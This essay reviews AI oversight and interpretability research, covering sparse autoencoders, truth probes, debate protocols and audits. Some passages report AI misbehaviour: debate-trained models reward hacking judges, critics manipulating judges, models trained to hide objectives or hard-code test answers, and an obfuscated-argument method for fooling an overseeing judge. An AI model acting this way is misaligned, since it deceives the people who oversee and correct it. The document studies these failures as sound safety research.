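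Later work supports the idea that the choice of latent matters, though it doesn't restore the original promise. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got SAEs close to LoRA's score on AxBench, but they used a supervised procedure to select and label latents. SAEs were attractive for steering partly because they don't need labelled examples of each concept, and the supervised procedure gives up some of that advantage. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is a poor strategy, which fits what Wu and colleagues saw when they used labels.

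Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict from the SAE's weights alone which latents would be easy to steer. How closely a latent's direction resembles its neighbours' was a moderately good predictor, but it worked less well in late layers. The prediction would be most useful there, because Arad and colleagues had found most of their high-scoring latents in those layers.

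As things stand, SAEs steer better than the first AxBench results suggested. Prompting still scores about twice as high as the best selected SAEs.

### Whether larger models would help CCS

Burns made a different kind of promise about scale when he argued in his companion post that a much larger language model, GPT-n, would represent whether a statement is true even when no human knows.

Burns asks readers to imagine a prompt that lists very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer. A model that can answer a new question of the same kind should continue the pattern by giving the correct answer. To do this, it has to infer that the writer of the text answers correctly, then work out the correct answer to the new question. Truth would therefore be useful for predicting the next word, and models tend to represent information that is useful for prediction. Burns adds that if models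 don't represent truth by default, a suitable prompt or a small change in training might make them do so.

One weakness he saw in this is that a model might know something without connecting it to sentences, much as a game-playing program can have superhuman skill without expressing it in words. His promise was about a refined version of CCS. He did not expect the published version to find what GPT-n believes, but he thought there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in improving it.

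The argument makes it plausible that a larger model would represent truth, but not that CCS would find it. Predicting text also requires knowing what different writers believe, and a larger model should be better at that too. Scale may therefore strengthen the model's representations of both truth and the beliefs CCS could find instead. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the planted distractions disrupted CCS most on Chinchilla, the largest of the three models. That is only weak evidence about size, because the models also differed in design and training.

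A proponent of the scaling argument could run a cleaner test on models that differ only in size, using questions whose answers people have only recently worked out. If the argument is right, CCS should be more accurate on these questions with larger models.

### Successors to CCS

Some of the easy improvements Burns pointed to were real. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues had only sketched a way to decide without labels. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang put that idea into practice in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, using the logic of "and". "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" is false because its second half is false. A probe with its ends swapped calls the first half false, the second half true and the whole sentence true. An "and" sentence can't be true when one half is false, so this contradiction shows, without any labels,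 that the ends are swapped.

Bashkansky and colleagues also improved CCS on autoregressive models, which write one token after another, by replicating Belrose and Mallen's earlier work. Burns had admitted that CCS seemed less consistent on such models and that he didn't understand why. This mattered because most large language models are autoregressive. Both repairs make CCS more reliable, but neither helps it tell truth from other features that are just as consistent.

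Cluster-norm tries to remove those other features by sorting the activations into groups and normalising each group separately. The film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" at the end show why this might work. The probe that tracked the last word gave 1 to every "positive" text ending in "Banana". If the "Banana" texts form their own group, the average for its "positive" texts is 1, and subtracting that average leaves nothing for the probe to use. The difference between true and false texts remains, because only about half of the texts in the group are true.

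The repair depends on the groups matching the distraction. If the groups instead separated good reviews from bad ones, every "positive" text in the first group would be true, and the normalisation would remove truth itself. Cluster-norm was a sensible remedy for a real defect, but when Canavan and colleagues tried it on a more natural distraction, maths problems that mentioned a professor's answer, it brought no appreciable improvement.

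EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed a successor called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. It looks for a direction that varies a lot between statements, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, and stays the same when someone rewords the question. The last condition addresses the sensitivity to wording that Farquhar and colleagues later demonstrated. But Alice's opinion of a film also stays the same when someone rewords the question, so a probe that tracked her opinion could satisfy all three conditions. Canavan and colleagues did not study these stricter kinds of consistency, and their results leave open how well such methods work in practice.

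Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others, then trains the model on those labels instead of using a probe. Wen and colleagues reported that ICM matched training on correct labels in several standard tasks, a much stronger result than CCS achieved.

Canavan and colleagues tested the prompting method that uses a model's own answers as examples, which is related to ICM but needs less compute. Previous work had found that its labels are often about as accurate as ICM's. In their mixture of maths and politics, this method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Those labels are coherent, since anyone who has seen a few of them can guess the rest. ICM selects for the same kind of coherence, so it may make the same mistake. But Canavan and colleagues didn't test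 ICM itself or any other method that retrains the model, and a critic who cites their result against ICM should say so.

### Which promises were kept

Proponents have mostly kept their promises of specific improvements. Gated SAEs solved shrinkage, Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption, and CCS no longer needs labels to identify which end of its direction means "true". Selecting latents by their effect on the output improved steering, though by less than Arad and colleagues claimed. Nobody has yet kept the broader promises that better SAEs would outperform simple methods at practical tasks, or that a better CCS would find what a model believes.

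The promise that a larger model will work deserves less patience than the promise that a better method will. The theorems that Farquhar and colleagues proved apply to the CCS loss whatever the size of the model, so a low loss isn't evidence of truth even in a larger one. To answer the objection, a successor has to add some further property that distinguishes truth from opinion, which a larger model or a cleaner normalisation alone doesn't do.

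No comparable proof exists for SAEs. Smith and colleagues were pessimistic about whether researchers could fix all the flaws in SAEs, but they also wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". Absorption looked like a built-in consequence of sparsity until Matryoshka SAEs reduced it. A proponent can therefore reasonably ask for more time to work on a particular flaw. Researchers can still use the test of harmful requests to check whether fixing it was worth the effort.

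## Checking the promise of a better debate protocol

Debate has also failed because of a flaw in its rules that patient judges and skilled debaters could not fix. Its proponents responded by writing new sets of rules, called protocols, and in two cases by proving theorems about them.

One way to check the promise of a better debate protocol is to test the new protocol on both the argument that defeated the old one and an honest argument that looks just like it. If the new protocol accepts both or rejects both, it still can't distinguish them.

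### What a limited judge could decide in principle

Irving and colleagues supported their 2018 proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They modelled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

Working alone, this judge can answer only questions in the class P. If an expert supplies a written proof for it to check, the judge can answer questions in the class NP, whose answers, like the solution to a sudoku, can be hard to find but are easy to check. If two debaters take turns for a polynomial number of steps, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

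In Go with a limit on the number of turns, for example, a computer might have to examine an astronomical number of games to find out whether Black can force a win. In a debate, the debater who says that Black can force a win plays Black, and the other plays White. If both play perfectly, Black wins exactly when the claim is true, so the judge only has to follow a single game and check that the moves are legal. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge doesn't need to read the whole transcript, because the number of places it has to check grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

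All of this depends on perfect play. A debater who knows that Black is winning, but not which move to make, can lose while defending the truth. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Repeated rule changes at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI tried debate with human participants in the second half of 2019, as Barnes, Christiano, Ouyang and Irving describe in a write-up from that period. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One expert defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. This was a demanding target, since later experiments mostly tested whether debate beat consultancy.

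Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team kept changing the rules in response, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list the changes. The main ones were these:

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Evading questions | Debaters list separate claims, and each round examines one disputed claim |
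| Making true claims that mislead when combined | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing what an ambiguous word means | Cross-examination |
| Asking the same question again and again | Debaters pay part of their score to choose the next claim |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is justified | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

The write-up illustrates cross-examination with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater might claim that there are five, with three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10", counting 5 twice. Whichever claim the opponent challenges, the debater can say that "between" includes 5 in that range. The new rule lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know which claim is being challenged. The dishonest debater must then either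 stick to one meaning of "between", which makes one claim false or leaves a gap in the argument, or risk giving contradictory answers.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. It is hard to test with people because they can't be copied, so the team had debaters return to an earlier point and replay the debate when an answer was unexpected. This required some good faith from the debaters.

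Each change addressed a tactic the team had seen, so these were more than vague promises of a better protocol. But the team does not appear to have published a final accuracy figure, and none of the rules in the table stopped the next tactic.

### Obfuscated arguments

In one debate about water squirting from pipes, Barnes played both sides. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed. The honest side was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano later called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

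A simplified version of their main example uses a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater still says that it is prime. He divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,024 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor of the number. Exactly one of these claims is false.

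The dishonest debater splits the 1,024 ranges in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is false for one of the halves, but she can't tell which without knowing something about the factor. She picks a half at random, he splits it again, and after ten rounds they reach a single range, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the factor. If it doesn't, the judge checks a true claim, finds nothing wrong and awards the debate to the dishonest debater. A number used in cryptography would need vastly more ranges, so the honest debater's chances would be far worse.

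Telling judges to believe a debater who says there must be an error somewhere would not help, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about an honest argument with 1,024 correct steps. In both cases the judge would see a long argument, a complaint that doesn't identify an error, and a step that turns out to be correct.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about physics, where an expert may be suspicious because of experience solving many similar problems, and that experience is hard to convey to a judge. They reported being able to construct hard-to-distinguish obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

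Their recipe is quite general. To defend a false conclusion F, the dishonest debater picks a related claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these statements is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, and nobody can tell which without settling A. He then defends each statement the same way, and after ten rounds of splitting, any particular statement has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

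This evidence shows that obfuscation is possible on ordinary questions, but not how common it would be. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, the answer was "Not systematically". New experts might have found some of the flaws in a later test.

Even so, the problem removed much of the theoretical case for debate. The 2018 theorem is still correct, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions that a single expert could support with a complete written proof, which the judge could check using some random choices. They had hoped that debaters could show that an enormous argument could be trusted by exploring small parts of it, but they called this hope overly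 optimistic and said they had no fix.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) stopped splitting the argument round by round. Instead, a debater has to write out the full argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent points to a faulty step, and the judge checks that one.

They proved that an honest debater can win with little more computing power than it takes to carry out the argument, and that the judge needs to make only a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. In the example with 1,024 ranges, the dishonest debater would have to show his work for every range, and the honest debater could read it until she found the error. With a number from cryptography, he could never finish writing out his work, but she could easily write out the quick test that shows the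 number has factors.

The proof depends on the full argument being short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that it may not be, even when an AI system can reach the conclusion quickly. The system may use concepts that compress a lot of reasoning, and it would have to replace each one with steps a layperson could follow. For a large piece of software, the debater would need to document how every part of the code works in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

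The new rules therefore remove obfuscation for arguments that debaters can write out, but do not cover the enormous arguments that had made debate attractive. Barnes and Christiano had noted that debaters with enough computing power could write down their entire proofs for a checker to examine. Doubly-efficient debate adds a guarantee that people do very little of the checking, which is useful but solves a smaller problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) goes further in the same direction by studying protocols that need only one expert and no opponent for this kind of problem.

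### Giving probabilities instead of finding errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting arguments into parts, but no longer required the opponent to find the error. The prover, Alice, breaks her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, by an amount determined by the size of Bob's error.

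Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob can tell which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

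These rules could put an honest Alice at a disadvantage. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can still say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his error on each subclaim is only 0.1. The protocol counters this by raising the stakes in every round, so that when a human checks a claim at the end, Bob loses more from his small remaining error than he gained earlier. How fast the stakes must rise depends on how fragile the argument is.

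Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure fragility with a number, ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing the conclusion. In the example, a change of 0.1 per subclaim was enough to make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 10. The paper contrasts this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If 40 of 60 studies do, about 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Each would need a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

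The main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times her chance of answering correctly, plus a small error. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, but he doesn't have to solve her intractable subproblems.

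Together, these make honesty Alice's best policy. The second part holds even when her argument is unstable, so instability can make the protocol reject a true answer but does not help a false one.

The theorem allows some fragile arguments, but its bound on the computation they require is very large. Consider a chain of 1,024 steps that must all be correct, split in half ten times. Each split has a ρ of 2, and the honest reward is at least 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. Bob's error has to be smaller than that to remove the incentive to lie, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the precision. This contributes a factor of more than four million, for an argument with only 1,024 steps to write out. The bound may be pessimistic, but it doesn't show that debate saves computation on this kind of argument. It also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split,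 which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

### Whether stability removes the problem

The three protocols do different things with an obfuscated argument and its honest twin.

| Protocol | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that is just as long and fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Debate by repeated splitting | Usually accepted | Accepted |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Rejected if written out in full | Accepted if written out in full |
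| Prover-estimator debate | Rejected | May be rejected |

Barnes and Christiano had asked for a way to tell the two arguments apart, which prover-estimator debate does not provide. The paper acknowledges that the protocol "cannot distinguish between true and false arguments made via unstable decompositions". Barnes and Christiano had already named the exception the protocol relies on when they wrote that people could trust an argument robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. To that extent, the stability condition restates the problem. The abstract's claim to "mitigate" obfuscation is more accurate than the title's claim to avoid it.

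The reply still has value because the new protocol, unlike the old one, does not reward obfuscation. Rejecting some true answers is much safer than accepting false ones. The condition also gives researchers a definite thing to look for, an argument supported by several independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends delicately on many uncertain judgements. That is reasonable for drug trials and legal cases, but less reassuring for a mathematical proof or a security system, where one mistake can invalidate the proof or compromise the system and extra evidence is not always available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could supply many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one.

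An earlier preprint also had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability, according to a footnote in the July 2026 version. Three researchers who joined as authors found and fixed the error. Anyone who cited the original theorem as a finished answer to obfuscation was relying on a faulty result.

### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The developers would train the system through debate to be honest. Their case would then rest on four claims:

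1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest once in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A theorem about a debate protocol can support only the second claim, and only if its assumptions hold. The sketch lists stable arguments, good human input and a protocol free of obfuscated arguments among the things still needed. It also says it remains unclear whether debate will work for debaters with limited computing power. The sketch focuses on settings where a few bad actions could not cause a disaster.

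The sketch states these gaps, so it is a research plan rather than evidence that debate is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a finished system.

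### Experiments that train debaters

Early attempts to train models to debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success in 2024. Later experiments have come closer to the original proposal, in which training should improve the answer itself.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate directly by training small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on reading-comprehension questions. Larger models judged the final subclaims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

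Guan and Hou rightly say that this does not refute the theory. But they also say in the abstract that agents "converge to degenerate strategies", and later that the failures are structural rather than a matter of scale. Their data show that this set-up failed to learn, but support neither statement. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, so it did not converge on a new strategy. Guan and Hou list small models and short debates among their limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They also trained the estimator to match correct labels, not to minimise the prover's reward as the protocol requires.

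Two larger experiments used a simpler protocol on mathematics problems. One model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a judge decides whether the solution is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). When they trained a model without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's real accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to win the judge's approval without solving the problems, which is called reward hacking. Training with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that peak and the peak reached by training on the correct answers. If those peaks were 60% and 80%, for example, training with a critic would have reached 69%.

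The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. It wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic" flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of its output because accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit. One debater prompt in the accompanying paper sets a maximum of 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit might also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

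A separate group saw the same behaviour in *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026). With a weak judge, solutions improved more than without a critic, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Some critics agreed that a solution was right, then attacked it in their final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The group blamed the protocol, which rewards the critic for every rejection and gives it the last word. They suggested simultaneous final statements and penalties for spurious criticism, but wondered whether fixing one failure after another would become "whack-a-mole". The main comparison used one training run per condition, and the group had put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

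These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, but they provide little evidence about obfuscation. Solutions to competition problems are short enough to write out in full, and neither experiment used prover-estimator rules. It is also unclear how much an adaptive opponent contributes. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) replaced training with selecting the best of many attempts, which takes less compute. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides.

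### Theorems and experiments as replies

A theorem is a suitable reply to the obfuscated arguments problem because the problem concerns strategies a debater could use. Even if no model obfuscated in an experiment, a more capable one might learn to. Under its assumptions, the theorem about prover-estimator debate covers every strategy available to Alice, including those nobody has thought of.

It can't establish those assumptions, though. In the theorem, the final human judgement is always correct, so a critic gains nothing by stating a claim more forcefully. Real judges can be misled, and some may be too weak to benefit from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The theorem also shows that honesty is the best strategy once both players respond well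 to each other, but it doesn't show that training will teach them to respond that way.

A proponent of prover-estimator debate could answer the main remaining doubt with an experiment that nobody has reported. They would train models under the full protocol on questions with known answers, pairing long honest arguments with obfuscated ones that experts can't distinguish from them. The theorem predicts that the obfuscated arguments will lose. The proponent should say in advance how many of the honest arguments will win, since that depends on how often true answers have stable arguments.

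## Checking a change of purpose

Proponents who narrow a claim promise less from the method at the same job, while those who change its purpose claim it is good at a different job. The new claim can be as strong as the original. For example, when SAEs did worse than linear probes at spotting harmful requests, a proponent could have narrowed the claim by saying that SAEs still spot many of them. A proponent who instead says that SAEs are good at discovering what makes people click on headlines has changed the purpose, and no further test on harmful requests can count against the new claim.

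There is nothing wrong with changing a method's purpose. Sildenafil was disappointing as a heart drug and then succeeded as Viagra. But that success didn't help the heart patients it was meant for, so readers should ask whether the new use serves the aim that made people want the method. They should also ask whether anyone has compared the method with a strong alternative for that use, because it may look good only for lack of competition. Finally, they can check whether proponents had suggested the new use before the bad results for the old one. If they had, they probably didn't choose it just because everything else had failed.

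### Discovering unknown concepts

In June 2025, *Position*, by Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and three colleagues, argued for a change of purpose. They later revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It distinguishes between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown concepts. Answering "Does this text mention dogs?" and making a model less sycophantic are tasks of the first kind, because someone has already chosen the concept. "What concepts predict engagement of news headlines?" is of the second kind, because the answer is itself a concept.

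"Unknown" has a modest meaning here. A researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts how many clicks a headline gets. In a footnote, Peng and colleagues count learning this as discovering an unknown concept.

They give reasons why SAEs should be better at discovery. Someone who can name a concept can train a probe on the full activations, whereas an SAE probe uses an imperfect reconstruction of them. Someone who wants a model to mention a concept can ask it to. Neither option helps people who can't say what they are looking for, but an SAE gives them a long but finite list of candidates.

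Their most relevant example for alignment comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". As soon as the model had written the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active, which suggests that it had a rhyme in mind before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues then changed the activations and confirmed this. A linear probe for "rabbit" might have shown the same thing, but only to someone who already suspected it. (They used close relatives of SAEs, which Peng and colleagues count as SAEs.)

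Peng and colleagues also argue that faulty latents can still be useful for discovery. A latent that was active on only half of the headlines about protests would be a poor detector of them. But if it led a researcher to suspect that protests affect clicks, the researcher could have a language model label every headline and measure the effect without using the latent again.

This works for any concept that an SAE has found, even if it has found it badly. It doesn't help with a concept that has no latent, because nobody will think to test it. Such a gap matters more to an inspector, who may approve a model after missing a dangerous behaviour, than to a social scientist, who loses a chance to learn something by missing a hypothesis.

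### Results that don't fit

The 2025 abstract says that the distinction between known and unknown concepts "cleanly separates" the negative results on SAEs from the positive ones, while the ICML abstract of *Position* says only "separates". The 2026 title also omits the 2025 title's advice not to use SAEs to act on known concepts.

The authors were right to drop the adverb, as a list of the main results shows.

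| Task | Concept | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text | Known | Lost to linear probes |
| Steering, original AxBench test | Known | Lost to prompting and other methods |
| Steering with selected latents | Known | Beat some of those methods, but not prompting |
| Removing a gender cue | Known | Worked, but so did deleting words |
| Explaining rhymes and addition | Unknown | Revealed unexpected steps, with no rival method reported |
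| Generating hypotheses about text | Unknown | Beat several other methods |
| Finding flaws in datasets | Unknown | Worked, but so did ordinary probes |
| Finding hidden behaviours in models | Unknown | Little benefit in the largest test |

In the revised text, Peng and colleagues now say that SAEs also have potential with known concepts, citing the improved steering results among others, and they concede in a new section that their position may be too strong. All the exceptions they mention favour SAEs. They don't discuss cases where SAEs were used for discovery and had no clear advantage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports such cases, but Peng and colleagues describe it as a study of detecting known concepts.

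The pattern may also partly reflect how hard researchers looked for rival methods. Discovery is harder to score than tasks with known concepts, which usually come with labels, scores and well-tested methods. Researchers therefore compared SAEs with strong rivals on known-concept tasks early.

### Whether the purpose was new

Proponents had proposed using SAEs for discovery before the probing results. In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues presented SAEs as a way to understand "unanticipated mechanisms" in neural networks. In the March 2025 post that reported their negative results, Smith and colleagues listed debugging mysterious failures, auditing models and generating hypotheses about labelled text among the uses that still looked promising.

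So the critics had conceded much of the case for discovery three months before Peng and colleagues made it. The remaining dispute was over how much that case was worth. In the exchange with Marks, Neel Nanda called finding unknown unknowns promising but "a weaker claim alone", and said his team had tested the stronger claims. He leaned towards thinking discovery should be the field's central focus, but saw good arguments on both sides.

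The change of purpose therefore passes the check on timing. But discovery alone might not have justified the original investment in SAEs, which was also motivated by hopes of a complete decomposition.

### Hypotheses about text

SAEs have done best against other methods in the analysis of large collections of text. Movva, Peng and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a procedure with three steps:

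1. Train an SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent in words.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains the last two steps in more detail. A statistical model can select among the candidates, for example LASSO, a regression that gives most of them a weight of zero. The language model then compares the texts on which a latent is most active with texts on which it is inactive.

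Movva and colleagues tested the procedure on news headlines and on speeches in Congress, where they looked for concepts that predict a speaker's party. They compared it with topic models, counts of short phrases, selecting entries of the embeddings directly, and prompting a language model for hypotheses. The SAE procedure produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

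These are sensible alternatives, and most people would try prompting a language model first. The main reservation is that the same five people invented the procedure, ran the comparison and wrote the position paper that cites it as one of its two leading examples. Other researchers have since taken up the idea. The 2026 paper on covariates extends the selection step to account for other influences on the outcome. For example, sports headlines might get more clicks only because editors put them at the top of the page. A researcher could check this by including position on the page and seeing whether the effect disappears.

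A long list of candidates also produces false leads. If 4,000 latents had nothing to do with clicks, about 200 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. Researchers therefore need to test the selected hypotheses on new texts or correct for the number of candidates. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which brings SAEs to economics, combines the search with formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

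This is a success, but most of it has little to do with the original aim. An SAE trained on embeddings of headlines can show what the headlines have in common, but not what a language model uses to answer a question or whether a model is deceptive.

Some applications come closer. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which SAEs helped explain the human judgements used for RLHF. In some of the data, people often preferred toxic responses and rejected responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer would want to know this before training a model on those judgements. However, the study supports SAEs as a way to inspect training data, which people can also do by reading it, searching it or having a language model summarise it.

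### Flaws in datasets

The only positive result for SAEs in the study of harmful requests was that their latents helped Smith and colleagues spot giveaways in the training data. The team thought it could plausibly have found these without SAEs, given more time.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* supports that guess. Besides the mislabelled grammar dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two kinds fairly well, with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while people's more often ended in a space. They then ran an ordinary linear probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

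The comparison favours the probe more than it should, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for when they tried it. They could easily recognise a list of punctuation marks as the answer. Someone who didn't know the flaw might have taken longer, or might never have thought of running the probe on unrelated text. A fairer test would give each method to people who don't know the flaw.

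Kantamneni and colleagues also say that SAEs keep some advantages here. Websites already offer descriptions of the latents in popular models, so they are easy to look up. An SAE can list several features separately, while a probe gives a single score. If a probe has learned to use both punctuation and length, the texts it scores highest may show only one of these, or a confusing mixture. These advantages could save a researcher time, but nobody in these studies measured how much.

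### Finding hidden behaviours in models

Auditing, which means investigating a model for unintended or hidden behaviour, is the form of discovery closest to what alignment researchers wanted from SAEs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded and that SAEs were among the tools that helped.

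But the organisers also found that semantic search of the training data, which finds texts by meaning rather than exact wording, was a good baseline. Marks, who helped to run the game, concluded that he had underestimated how well people can understand training data without interpretability methods. He took this as a reason to think less of interpretability in general, not of SAEs in particular.

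Outside auditors can't always use semantic search, because they may not have the training data. The search also relies on documents that describe the behaviour, so it may be less useful for behaviour that emerges in training without anybody having described it. The game therefore doesn't rule out a use for SAEs, but a single hidden objective is too little evidence to tell how useful they are.

Sheshadri and colleagues later built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and the other half from documents describing it. All had further training to stop them from disclosing the behaviour when asked.

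The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate model checked whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having the audited model continue raw text, without the usual conversation format, from many varied openings supplied by an auxiliary model. Having the audited model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%, and forcing its answers to begin with chosen words raised it to 51.6%. All three tools require more control over the input than an ordinary user has, but not access to activations.

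SAEs provided "little benefit" on any type of model. This was a direct test of the new purpose, since Peng and colleagues list finding language models' undesirable behaviours among the possible uses of SAEs. Hostility to SAEs doesn't explain the result either, since Ewart, one of the researchers, had co-written one of the 2023 papers that introduced SAEs for language models, and Marks also took part.

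SAEs did help in one case, where some models had been trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With SAEs, it saw latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But the best methods that used no activations succeeded in 15.

A proponent could blame the investigator. On models that cheat at programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the SAE tool produced latents about the format of competitive programming problems. That was a good clue, and a more capable investigator might have used it, but this one kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

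The SAE tool also had handicaps. It showed latents that were active on 50 generic prompts, while the best tools let the investigator suggest what kinds of prompt to try. The company Goodfire had released the SAEs for the original Llama model, so they may have lacked latents for whatever the extra training added.

These objections are reasonable, but they don't explain why activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words, did better. The oracles were also run on 50 generic prompts and used by the same investigator. They were among the best of the tools that used activations, and they led to 14 successes out of 16 on the models sceptical of AI regulation.

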